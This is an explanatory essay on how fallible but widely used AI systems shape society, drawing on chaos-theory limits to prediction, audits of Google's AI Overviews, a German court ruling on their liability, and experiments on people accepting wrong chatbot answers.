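# How powerful but fallible AI systems influence society

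## What it means for an AI system to be fallible and influential

A fallible artificial intelligence (AI) system is one that is sometimes wrong, including on matters where people rely on it. Every AI system in use today is fallible, and many have considerable influence, meaning that they affect what people believe or do, or the state of the world, whether or not anyone intended it. Search engines place AI-written summaries above their links. Landlords and traders use software for advice on prices, drivers follow the route an app picks, and people bring medical and legal questions to chatbots. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on large amounts of text to produce text.

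An AI system can influence society long before it is close to omniscient (knowing everything) or omnipotent (able to do anything). No existing system is either, though debates about the power of AI often begin with these extremes. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a research institute in Washington, pointed out that AI had already made disinformation easier to produce, and that advances well short of superintelligence (intelligence far above the human level) could widen inequality.

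Influence also differs from knowledge, intelligence and control. Knowledge is correct information, intelligence is the ability to turn information into good predictions and plans, and control is the ability to bring about a chosen outcome and maintain it despite disturbances. A system can have influence with very little of any of these. Suppose a forecaster wrongly announces a storm and a town cancels its fair. The forecast was false, took no skill to make and led to an outcome nobody wanted, but it still changed what the town did. Conversely, a computer can hold the right answer to an important question and have no influence because nobody consults it.

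Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) draw a related distinction more formally in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They define the efficacy of an AI agent (a system that pursues goals by taking actions) as its ability to perceive its environment and have a causal effect on it. Efficacy depends on what the agent can do in its surroundings and on how much those surroundings matter to human life. Some agents act only inside simulations, and some act on physical objects. In what the paper calls a mediated environment, an agent affects the world only through people who read its output and act on it. On the paper's scale from E.0 to E.5, an agent with intermediate powers that works through people gets the same rating, E.3, as an agent with tightly limited powers over physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy, the capacity to act without outside direction, as a separate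 dimension, so a program that does nothing until someone asks it a question can still rate highly on efficacy. However, they rate one agent at a time and mention speed and scale of use only as possible additions. Scale of use accounts for most of the influence of a system that answers millions of people a day.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and describe some advanced AI systems as de facto centres of power, a fourth kind of actor in society beside people, the state and enterprises. They are describing how the systems function, not attributing personhood to them. Their five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) help distinguish influence from control. A chatbot, for example, can have a lot of epistemic power, over what people take to be true, and no physical power. The phrase "centre of power" fits less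 well because it suggests that someone or something is directing events, and influential mistakes usually happen without anyone directing them.

### The chaos argument against omniscience

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that no machine, however intelligent, could know everything that matters. They assume a machine with unlimited cognitive ability, memory and computing power, constrained only by the laws of physics. They use chaos theory to dispute Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 idea that an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything at one instant could calculate the whole future. In a chaotic system, uncertainty grows exponentially with time. Exact knowledge of the starting point might give an exact forecast, but approximate knowledge gives an approximately right one only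 for a while. Some uncertainty always remains, because instruments have finite precision, calculations round off, outside forces intrude, and heat and quantum effects add noise at small scales.

Heninger (2023) calculated how errors grow in an idealised game of pinball, in which a ball bounces among three round disks without friction or slope. Each disk has radius R, and the gap between disks is L. A ball whose path runs a distance b to one side of a disk's centre strikes the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. If the aim is off by a tiny amount db, the angle of impact is off by db/(R cos θ), which is at least db/R. The rebound doubles this error, so the ball's new direction is off by at least 2db/R, and by the time the ball has crossed the gap it is out of place by at least (2L/R) × db. With disks of radius 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5, so after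 N bounces the error is at least 5^N times its starting size. An initial error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to at least 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so no one can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk.

The same formula explains why better measurement buys so little. Turned around, it gives the number of bounces that a given precision allows:

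N = log(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error) ÷ log 5

The number of bounces that can be predicted grows only with the logarithm of the measurement's precision, so each tenfold improvement adds about 1.4 bounces. A camera that locates the ball to a thousandth of a millimetre makes it possible to predict the ball's position to within 2 cm for about six bounces. A measurement ten thousand times finer, down to the width of an atom, adds fewer than six more. Quantum mechanics then limits further gains, because fixing the ball's position more tightly makes its velocity less certain. More intelligence does not help, since the difficulty is in measuring the ball rather than working out the geometry.

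Weather is the standard real example, and meteorologists have measured how far more precise starting data can extend a forecast. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues estimated that day-to-day forecasts were useful for around 10 days ahead, up from 7 days three decades earlier. They then ran the European weather centre's model in groups of ten forecasts, first with starting conditions that differed by as much as present measurement error and then with differences a tenth as large. The tenfold improvement extended the useful range by up to 5 days. In one case, a forecast begun on 24 December 2015 failed to predict a cold surge over northern Europe 15 days later. A second run from an almost identical starting point predicted slightly warmer weather than usual in northern Europe and extreme cold in most of the United States.

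AI weather models have since made the exact limit less certain. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a machine-learning model, to make its forecasts match the actual weather of 2020. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average across 732 starting times, and in a subset of longer runs some skill lasted to 33 days. However, the method required knowing the outcome in advance, and nobody has yet found such starting conditions in real time. Part of the gain also came from cancelling GraphCast's errors. Another model, Pangu-Weather, improved by at most 21% when it started from the same conditions. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) got similar improvements by adjusting GraphCast instead of the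 starting conditions.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason for caution about the 30-day result. It found that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect, the very fast growth of very small errors that limits how far ahead physics-based models can forecast. It traces this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. The omission lengthens the forecast range. Pangu-Weather gives skilful forecasts for 9.3 days when it runs in 24-hour steps, but for only 2.0 days when it runs in one-hour steps. A long forecast range in a model of this kind is therefore weak evidence about the atmosphere itself. Heninger and Johnson's statement that weather simulations become useless after about 10 days now looks too simple, but the exponential growth of errors behind it still holds. Even in Vonich and Hakim's optimised forecasts,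 errors doubled every 5.8 days through most of the first two weeks.

Much about a chaotic system can still be predicted. Short-term forecasts can be accurate because errors need time to grow. Statistics can also be predictable, so we can say that a given day next January in Oslo will probably be cold, even though we can't predict its exact temperature. Some slow-moving parts of a chaotic system also stay predictable after the details no longer are. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) presents a weather model that forecasts only those parts, and on several measures it beat the European centre's physics-based forecasts five to six weeks ahead. Heninger and Johnson add that in some systems the statistics can also shift unpredictably, in which case even the averages can't be predicted.

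AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reports both chaotic and non-chaotic dynamics in people at every scale from molecules to societies. It rejects the strong claim that human behaviour is unpredictable in the long run, because some behaviour can be predicted far ahead. Heninger and Johnson infer that precise, long-term manipulation of one person might be hard even for a superintelligence. That is plausible, but it offers little protection against influence over crowds. A company that wants to sell more umbrellas needs to know how many people will respond to an advertisement, not which ones.

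### The reply that ample room remains

Critics accept the mathematics of chaos but dispute its implications. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) defines headroom as the gap between human ability and the best possible ability. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom because people already play it perfectly. Chess had plenty, and machines have beaten the best humans since 1997. In pinball, no player, human or machine, can do well once the ball is loose among the disks. Chaos makes some tasks resemble pinball, but this doesn't establish how many resemble chess. The page concludes that humans with narrow AI tools would probably not keep up with a superintelligence.

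*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments of this type would also imply that humans can't plan successfully, even though they do so in the same chaotic world. Chaos would hold a machine near the human level only if people had already found nearly all the regularities in that world, and nobody has given a reason to believe they have.

The other objection is that people can control a system without being able to predict it well. In the discussion of Heninger's essay titled *You can't predict a game of pinball*, one commenter argued that fast reactions can make up for poor foresight. The hot gas in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, yet engineers contain it with control systems that are fast but not especially sophisticated. Heninger noted that expert pinball players trap the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps where its path is reliable. Some can keep a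 ball in play for days, according to a remark quoted in the same discussion. This refutes any claim that chaos limits skill in general, but this kind of control requires continuing contact with the system. AI Impacts observes that steering the weather, for example, would require adjusting the inputs daily. An AI adviser has that kind of contact with users who return every day.

So the chaos argument rules out omniscience, but it doesn't put a useful upper bound on influence. Whether a machine within these limits could cause a catastrophe is a separate dispute. For existing systems, the practical question is how much difference they make and what that depends on.

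### Reach, uptake and change per use

Multiplying three quantities gives a rough estimate of a system's influence. The first is reach, the number of people, transactions or places that the system touches. The second is uptake, the share of its outputs that people or machines act on. The third is the change that each use produces.

An AI system that few people act on can still influence more choices than a much more persuasive one if it reaches far more people. Suppose a system gives one answer each to 1 billion people, 2% of them act on it, and acting on it raises a person's chance of making some choice, such as buying a product, by 1 percentage point. The system would cause 200,000 extra purchases (20 million × 0.01). If a more persuasive system reached 1 million people, half of them acted on its answer, and doing so raised their chance of buying by 10 points, it would cause 50,000 extra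 purchases (500,000 × 0.1), a quarter as many.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) similarly divides political persuasion into exposure to a message and the effect on those exposed. In two survey experiments with 10,417 participants, LLMs persuaded people about as well as real campaign advertisements did. In simulations that included the cost of getting voters to see the material, persuading one voter cost $48 to $74 with LLMs, compared with $100 with traditional methods. The paper nevertheless concluded that chatbots probably posed no substantial threat to democracies at the time, because it was difficult to expose voters to them on a large scale. That exposure can grow quickly even if the models become no more persuasive.

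The product doesn't measure whether the change was good or bad, how long it lasts, or whether anyone can undo it. It counts a changed breakfast order the same as a changed cancer treatment. It is also hard to measure, because some people who appear to follow advice would have done the same thing without it. A change in one person can also spread or fade as people talk to one another. And some predictions change the thing they predict because people act on them, which researchers call performative prediction. For example, when an app forecasts that a road will be empty, drivers can fill it by choosing that route.

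The effect of influence also depends on how concentrated it is. Suppose the choice in the example is a vote. The billion-person system shifts opinion by an average of 0.02 points across its audience, which would decide almost no election. The smaller system shifts opinion by 5 points across its audience of a million. If those people are the voters of one city, it could decide who becomes mayor, even though its total influence is a quarter of the larger system's.

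### Correlated error

How errors are distributed across a population also matters, even when the error rate stays the same. Suppose 1,000 people each consult a different adviser about the same question. Every adviser is wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. On a typical question, about 100 people get a wrong answer, and the share varies with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point (the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 1,000). If all 1,000 instead consult one adviser who is also wrong 10% of the time and gives everyone the same answer, they all get a wrong answer on 10% of questions and none of them do on the rest.

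Over a hundred questions, both arrangements produce about 10,000 wrong answers. With separate advisers, the errors are spread across every question, and people who get a wrong answer have neighbours who were told something different. With a single adviser, everyone is wrong together on about ten questions, and nobody can spot the mistake by comparing answers. Second opinions are affected too. Two independent advisers are both wrong 1% of the time, but someone who asks the same adviser twice is still wrong 10% of the time. This is correlated error, in which the same mistake occurs in many places at once because they all depend on the same system or on similar ones. Most real cases lie between the two extremes. For traders whose errors partly overlap, a short formula gives the size of the combined swing.

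Using several AI systems gives limited protection against errors, because different models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another, and measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Some agreement arises by chance when a question has only a few wrong options, but the overlap was substantial. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no known public connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more correlated errors. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes may be common to every leading system.

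### Four kinds of data

Much of an AI system's influence comes from the data its operator can gather. Data about the world, such as maps, prices and published text, make the system's answers more accurate, which gives people a reason to rely on them. But these data also go out of date, often with no visible sign.

A system with data about each user, such as location, past questions or income, can tailor its output to that person. This can increase both uptake and the effect of each use. It can also make mistakes harder to notice, because two users who compare answers may have received different ones.

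Operators learn which outputs worked from clicks, ratings, purchases and return visits, and wide reach helps them learn more. To reliably detect a difference between a wording that 51% of people accept and one that 50% accept, an operator needs roughly 40,000 people per wording by the usual statistical standards. A service with a billion users can run that comparison many times a day, without any theory of why people prefer one wording to another. The comparison measures what people accept, whether or not it is true.

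An AI supplier that serves several competing firms receives data from all of them. It may hold figures on costs, prices or demand that no single client could see, which can improve its advice. But the same advice goes to companies that would otherwise have decided separately, so any error in it, or any tendency to push prices one way, spreads across the market.

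## Google's AI Overviews and the number of wrong answers they give

An AI Overview is a short, LLM-written answer that Google places above the links on its search results page. Google launched the feature in 2024, and it had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026, according to company figures in EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. Overviews appear in ordinary searches, so people see them without choosing to open a chatbot. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) points out that many readers may not realise that a machine wrote them.

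Google does not publish its exact rules for when an Overview appears. In general, it shows one when it expects AI to add something to the ordinary results and has high confidence in the answer, and it avoids showing one on topics that are sensitive, dangerous or changing fast. A version of Gemini, Google's LLM, writes the text from web pages that the search system has found. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets the model draw on those pages as well as what it learned in training. The text links to the pages it cites, usually about eight. Google says that Overviews therefore generally don't hallucinate (state made-up facts) in the way other LLM products do.

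Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending US queries through Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026, each in a fresh browser with no search history. Only 13.7% produced an Overview. The share was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest, and it reached 84.3% for queries that began with "how". Xu and colleagues suspect that people who type out full questions tend to know less about the subject and rely more on the answer. Political queries produced Overviews 7.5% of the time and health queries 26.6%, so Google does not limit Overviews equally on all sensitive subjects.

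### How often the answers are correct

At the request of the New York Times, the AI start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers that OpenAI built to test LLMs. *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?*, the Star's reprint of the Times article, reports the results of two rounds. Overviews answered 85% of the questions correctly in October 2025, when Gemini 2 handled the most complex ones, and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3.

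Over the same months, correct answers became harder to confirm from the pages they linked to. Oumi called a correct answer ungrounded if the linked pages did not fully support it, and the ungrounded share of correct answers rose from 37% to 56% by February. Although accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, these results imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% (0.85 × 0.63) to about 40% (0.91 × 0.44).

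Some mistakes came from poor sources and others from misreading good ones. Google gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in May 1986. Of the three pages it linked to, one gave no date, one was inexact and one, a Wikipedia article, gave both years. When asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was inducted into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google said there was no record of it, although it linked to the organisation's own list of members, which included him.

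A Google spokesperson disputed the test, saying that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and does not reflect what people search for. The second objection is more serious. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains that SimpleQA consists of questions that at least one AI model had already got wrong, so error rates on it are higher than they would be on easier questions. Oumi also used an AI model to mark the answers, and that model can make mistakes. Google may answer the same search differently a few seconds later, so a second run would not give exactly the same results.

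These objections do not explain the improvement between the rounds, and neither does sampling error, which is only about 1 percentage point either way with 4,326 questions. But the objections mean that the 9% error rate applies to difficult questions with one short answer, and only to the version Google was running in February 2026. The Decoder notes that a later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a much lower hallucination rate than Gemini 3 on a different benchmark.

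### Wrong claims and unsupported claims

A claim is wrong if it does not match the facts, and unsupported if the pages cited for it do not back it up. Many unsupported claims are true, as the Oumi test found. A supported claim can still be wrong if the cited page is mistaken.

Xu and colleagues measured only whether the pages cited in AI Overviews supported the Overviews' claims. They used an LLM to split the text of 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims. For most of the other 11.0%, no cited page mentioned the point (7.0% of all claims). A cited page contradicted 2.7% of all claims, and the cited pages disagreed with each other on 1.4%.

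One Overview, for example, wrongly stated that the crewed Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, although according to its own source the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without going into orbit. Another named a ticket seller for the Coachella festival that none of its sources mentioned, though that claim may well be right.

Every claim was supported in 41.9% of the Overviews, while fewer than half were supported in 2.7%. Health had the highest share of supported claims of any topic, at 94.8%, which suggests that Google takes more care where mistakes are dangerous. Xu and colleagues found little relation between the credibility of the cited pages and how faithfully an Overview reported them, so choosing better sources would probably not solve the problem of unsupported claims.

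The true rate of unsupported claims is probably below 11.0%. The researchers did not collect text from social media and video sites, so a claim that rested on a Facebook post or a YouTube video could count as unsupported. If all the claims this might affect were in fact supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts caused a similar problem, because the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers' software read them. The LLM's marking seems reliable, since human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they checked. The sample is not very representative, because all the searches came from one place in the United States, all were on trending topics, and about half were about sports.

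### Estimating the number of errors

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, and the New York Times reported that it therefore gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The calculation is short:

5 trillion searches ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 571 million searches an hour

571 million × 9% ≈ 51 million wrong answers an hour

This assumes that every search produces an Overview. If only 13.7% do, as in the sample of trending queries, the result is much smaller:

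571 million × 13.7% × 9% ≈ 7 million wrong answers an hour

Both figures are estimates, because nobody has checked a representative sample of real searches. The 9% comes from questions chosen for their difficulty, and Google says it shows Overviews where it is confident of the answer, so the error rate on real searches could be much lower. The 13.7% comes from a list of trending queries, each counted equally no matter how many people typed it. The true figure could be higher if real searches include more long questions, which often produce Overviews, or lower if they include more searches by people who only want to find their bank's website.

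The result also depends on what counts as an error. A SimpleQA question has a single fact as its answer, but the average Overview in the audit contained about 13 claims. Cited pages contradicted 2,609 of the claims in the audit, or roughly one for every three Overviews. At 78 million Overviews an hour (13.7% of 571 million), that rate would produce about 27 million contradicted claims an hour, though some of those claims would be true.

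Still, the total is probably large. Even if the error rate on real searches were a tenth of the rate in the Oumi test, so that more than 99% of answers were right, the lower estimate would be about 700,000 wrong answers an hour.

Users may not believe the wrong answers they see, however. Xu and colleagues did not measure what users do with the answers, and experiments are needed to show how people respond to wrong answers they never asked for. Many of the errors would be trivial, such as a wrong date for a concert. The errors are correlated, but only partly, because Google can give different answers to identical searches.

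### Comparison with ordinary search and other assistants

Ordinary search results also contain errors. A person who looked up the Bob Marley museum on Wikipedia, for example, would have found two different years. The Decoder observes that the Oumi test does not address the most important question, which is whether people end up with more correct information than they would without Overviews.

The audit by Xu and colleagues offers some indirect evidence, using a credibility score from 0 to 1 that combines expert and public ratings of news sites. The pages cited in Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results, half of which led to social media, video sites and similar platforms. But the first link, which may get the most attention, averaged 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the pages cited in Overviews for the same searches. Someone who opens only the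 first link would therefore reach slightly more credible sites without Overviews. The score covers only some of the pages, though, and a credible site can still be wrong about a particular fact.

A direct test would give Overviews to a random half of a group of users and then check what everyone believed. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, which found that users were no more satisfied when they had Overviews. This is some evidence against a large benefit, but people's satisfaction with an answer may not reflect whether it is correct.

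Audits of other AI assistants have found similar or worse problems. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a major accuracy problem in 20%. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Several models gave misinformation, sometimes even after Full Fact had published an article on the claim.

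These results don't show that Overviews are more accurate than chatbots. The EBU and BBC counted poor sourcing and missing context as problems, and Full Fact chose questions about known falsehoods. News also changes quickly, whereas the answers to SimpleQA questions stay the same.

### Clicks and publishers' income

Overviews also affect the websites they draw on, even when the answers are correct. The Pew Research Center examined 68,879 Google searches from March 2025. According to EconoTimes, users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and in 15% of visits to pages without one. This doesn't prove that the summaries caused the difference, because the searches that produce them differ from those that don't. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg may be less likely to click on anything, with or without an Overview.

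Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem by randomly assigning who saw Overviews. They found that Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. A separate study that Xu and colleagues cite estimated that Overviews cut traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%.

At least half of the pages cited in the audited Overviews carried display advertising, so publishers often lose income when readers don't click through. The music site Stereogum blamed Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell by 90%. In a survey of premium publishers, visits from Google search fell by a median of 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025 compared with the year before. Unlike the experiment, these reports don't separate the effect of Overviews from other causes.

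Google has since let website owners keep their pages out of its AI search features, an option available worldwide by the end of August 2026. Sites that opt out get no traffic from those features, so a publisher that leaves may lose the remaining clicks to a competitor that stays in. If enough other sites stay in, the Overview will appear anyway.

Xu and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which reliable sites lose income and publish less, Overviews draw more on unedited user posts, and the quality of Overviews falls, further weakening the incentive to do original reporting. Nobody has yet shown that this is happening. If it does happen, Overviews could make the web less accurate even as their own error rate falls, and a test like Oumi's would not detect the decline.

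### False information planted by others

Some errors in Overviews begin with people who want to deceive. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on a US case in which the FBI alleges that two people defrauded at least 26 women of about $1.3 million. One of them allegedly posed as a player for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team. According to court documents, some of the women became suspicious and looked him up online, where results from search engines and AI sometimes supported his claim. He also allegedly posted screenshots of an Overview that described him as a player. A court has yet to rule on the charges.

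If the allegations are true, the women sensibly looked for a second source, but this precaution failed because the Overview repeated the man's own false claims. An Overview can make this problem worse than a list of links would, because it removes the claim from its original setting. When a boast from a man's own social media account appears at the top of a Google page, it looks like a fact that somebody has checked.

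Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, showed the same weakness with a harmless example. He invented a hot-dog-eating championship, and within a day Google ranked him first among technology journalists who competed in such events. Google replied that its protections against spam block the overwhelming majority of manipulation and that most examples of this kind involve searches nobody would really make. That is a fair point about hot-dog contests, but it is weaker for a search on a private person's name, where there may be few other pages to contradict a lie.

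### The Munich ruling

In Germany, two publishing companies took Google to court over Overviews that linked them to scams. The Regional Court of Munich I decided the case on 28 May 2026 in LG München I (2026). The disputed answers appeared in January 2026 when someone searched for a publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The Overview answered yes and described subscription traps, unexpected bills and frequent changes of name. It had confused the publishers with unrelated companies.

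The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had used and referred the lawyers to an online form. Three weeks later, it asked for more information. According to the publishers, a search on 10 February still produced much the same text. A later version of the Overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

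The court granted most of what the publishers wanted through an interim injunction, a temporary order that applies until a full trial or settlement. Google must not repeat the listed claims and faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

Under German case law, a search engine operator is normally liable for the content of other people's pages only if it fails to act after someone points out an obvious violation. The court held that this protection did not cover Overviews because they are Google's own content. The text had its own wording and structure, including a list of things the reader should do. Above all, it made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google can also compare an Overview with its sources, whereas it can't investigate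 every page on the web. People need search engines to use the internet, but they can manage without Overviews. For the same reasons, Google could not rely on the protection that the EU's Digital Services Act gives to companies that host other people's content.

The judges also noted that the publishers could not have sued the linked websites, since those sites had never made the false claims. If Google was not responsible either, the publishers would have had no effective remedy unless the falsehood was obvious.

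Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that people are responsible for their false statements even if others can check them, just as a newspaper is liable for a false headline even if the article corrects it. It added that Overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The Oumi results strengthen the court's position, because checking often fails when the linked pages don't fully support even the correct answers. The court gave little weight to Google's free speech interest, reasoning that an opinion generated by an algorithm expresses nobody's conviction and that offering such answers is mainly a business activity.

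The ruling may be narrower than it appears. The court did not decide whether Google has to check an Overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that the duty to check after a complaint could matter more to search companies than the finding that Overviews are their own content. A company can meet that duty with a good complaints process, but it can't guarantee that every answer is correct.

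Another German court took a different view four days later. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to AI-generated search answers about imitations of its scents. According to Grünecker, the court rejected the claims because users understand such answers as summaries of other websites. Both rulings could stand, because the Berlin case was about trademarks and unfair competition and the Munich case was about reputation. But the courts disagree about how an ordinary reader understands an Overview, and a higher court may have to settle the question.

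Google announced on 12 June 2026 that it would appeal against the Munich ruling. *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the case concerns "specific and narrow errors", not how Overviews work in general. The ruling was not yet final at that point, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026).

Even if the ruling survives, lawsuits can correct only a tiny share of wrong answers. This case took four months from the first disputed search to the judgment and covered the answers to only one search phrase. It also depended on victims who noticed the error and could afford lawyers. Someone who gets a wrong answer about a medicine may never learn that it was wrong. The threat of liability could still have a broad effect if it leads companies to show fewer AI answers. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google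 Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) points out that Google could remove Overviews in Germany and keep its search engine, but a chatbot company has no such option because the generated text is its whole service.

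## Experiments in which people receive wrong AI advice

The influence of a fallible AI system depends partly on how often people accept its mistakes. Deference, which means accepting a system's answer in place of one's own judgment, is hard to study because it is usually sensible. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time on some subject and a user is right 50% of the time, the user will do better by copying every answer than by thinking each question through. An observer who sees only the copying can't tell whether the user made a good decision to delegate or failed to think. Researchers therefore need cases in which the advice is wrong.

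### Film questions that the AI got wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) used film trivia to create a case in which AI advice is usually wrong. The questions were about small visual details, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* and the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Few people write about such details online, so an LLM has little information about them and tends to make up an answer. The model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. For example, it answered at different times that Monica drives a Fiat 500, an Alfa Romeo and a Fiat 600, but she drives a Toyota Aygo.

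Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered the same six questions. The researchers randomly gave some of them access to the AI's answers and the others no AI. Everyone could reply "I don't know". The main measure was the share of questions on which people withheld an answer. Blank replies and random typing also counted as withholding.

In Study 1a, some of the 314 participants could send each question to the live model. Those without AI withheld an answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those with AI. The model failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so Study 1b, with 310 participants, used answers the model had given earlier. The difference was larger in that study, at 44% without AI and 3% with it.

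Study 2, with 812 participants, also measured accuracy and confidence. Among people who were not paid for accuracy, those without AI answered 28% of the questions correctly and those with AI only 10%. The AI must therefore have led some people to give up answers they would otherwise have got right, not only to fill blanks with wrong guesses.

On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. People who withheld an answer also rated their confidence, which may have lowered the average in the group without AI, but this explains little of the gap. Even if all of them had entered zero, those who answered would have averaged only about 36 (29.6 ÷ 0.83).

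The accuracy figures are less clear-cut. They probably exaggerate the harm, because the marking accepted vague answers such as "a car" for Monica's vehicle, which a person guessing alone is more likely to write than someone who has just read the name of a particular car model. One or two of the 18 stored AI answers were also acceptable, so a person who copied everything would have scored about 6% to 11%. Unpaid participants with AI scored between 7% and 11% in the three experiments that measured accuracy, roughly what complete copying would produce.

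### The effect of paying for accuracy

In Studies 2, 3 and 4, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for withholding an answer. Answering therefore earned money on average only if the answer was more likely to be right than wrong. In Study 3, with 843 participants, the rule appeared beside every question, because people in Study 2 had seen it only once and might have forgotten it. Study 3 also left out the confidence ratings because they might have encouraged guessing. In Study 4, with 853 participants, the AI's answer appeared automatically, much as AI Overviews appear in Google searches.

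| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Withheld, no AI | Withheld, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment made people with access to AI more accurate in all three experiments. It also reduced the number of questions, out of six, on which they asked for advice, from 5.4 to 4.9 in Study 2 and from 5.3 to 4.5 in Study 3. In Study 4 they couldn't avoid seeing the advice, but payment still doubled their accuracy, so some of them must have rejected the advice.

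Even so, paid participants with AI lost money in Study 4. They answered about 79% of the questions wrong and 14% right, which works out to an average loss of about 39 cents over six questions. Paid participants without AI lost about 4 cents on average, and anyone who answered "I don't know" to every question would have lost nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered a prediction that the data did not support. They expected payment to make people withhold answers more often, and AI access to weaken this effect. In Study 3, payment raised the withholding rate by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 points with it, but the difference between these increases was not statistically significant, nor was it in Studies 2 and 4. Payment had a proportionally larger effect on people with AI because their withholding rate started so close to zero. However, the margin of error on the difference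 in Study 3 is about 8 points either way, so the experiment can't rule out that AI access weakened the effect somewhat.

### Cognitive surrender

The film experiments gave people almost nothing but wrong advice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, mixed right and wrong advice at random so that they could compare the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. Their 1,372 participants solved problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind quickly. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

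In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People working alone solved 45.8% of the problems. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They opened it on slightly more than half of the problems and followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

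Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over a specific task, such as a sum, but stays in charge of the reasoning. Shaw suggests one reason for surrender in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), their business school's account of the work. Human experts show doubt and admit when a subject is outside their field, which prompts people to question them, but AI rarely does either.

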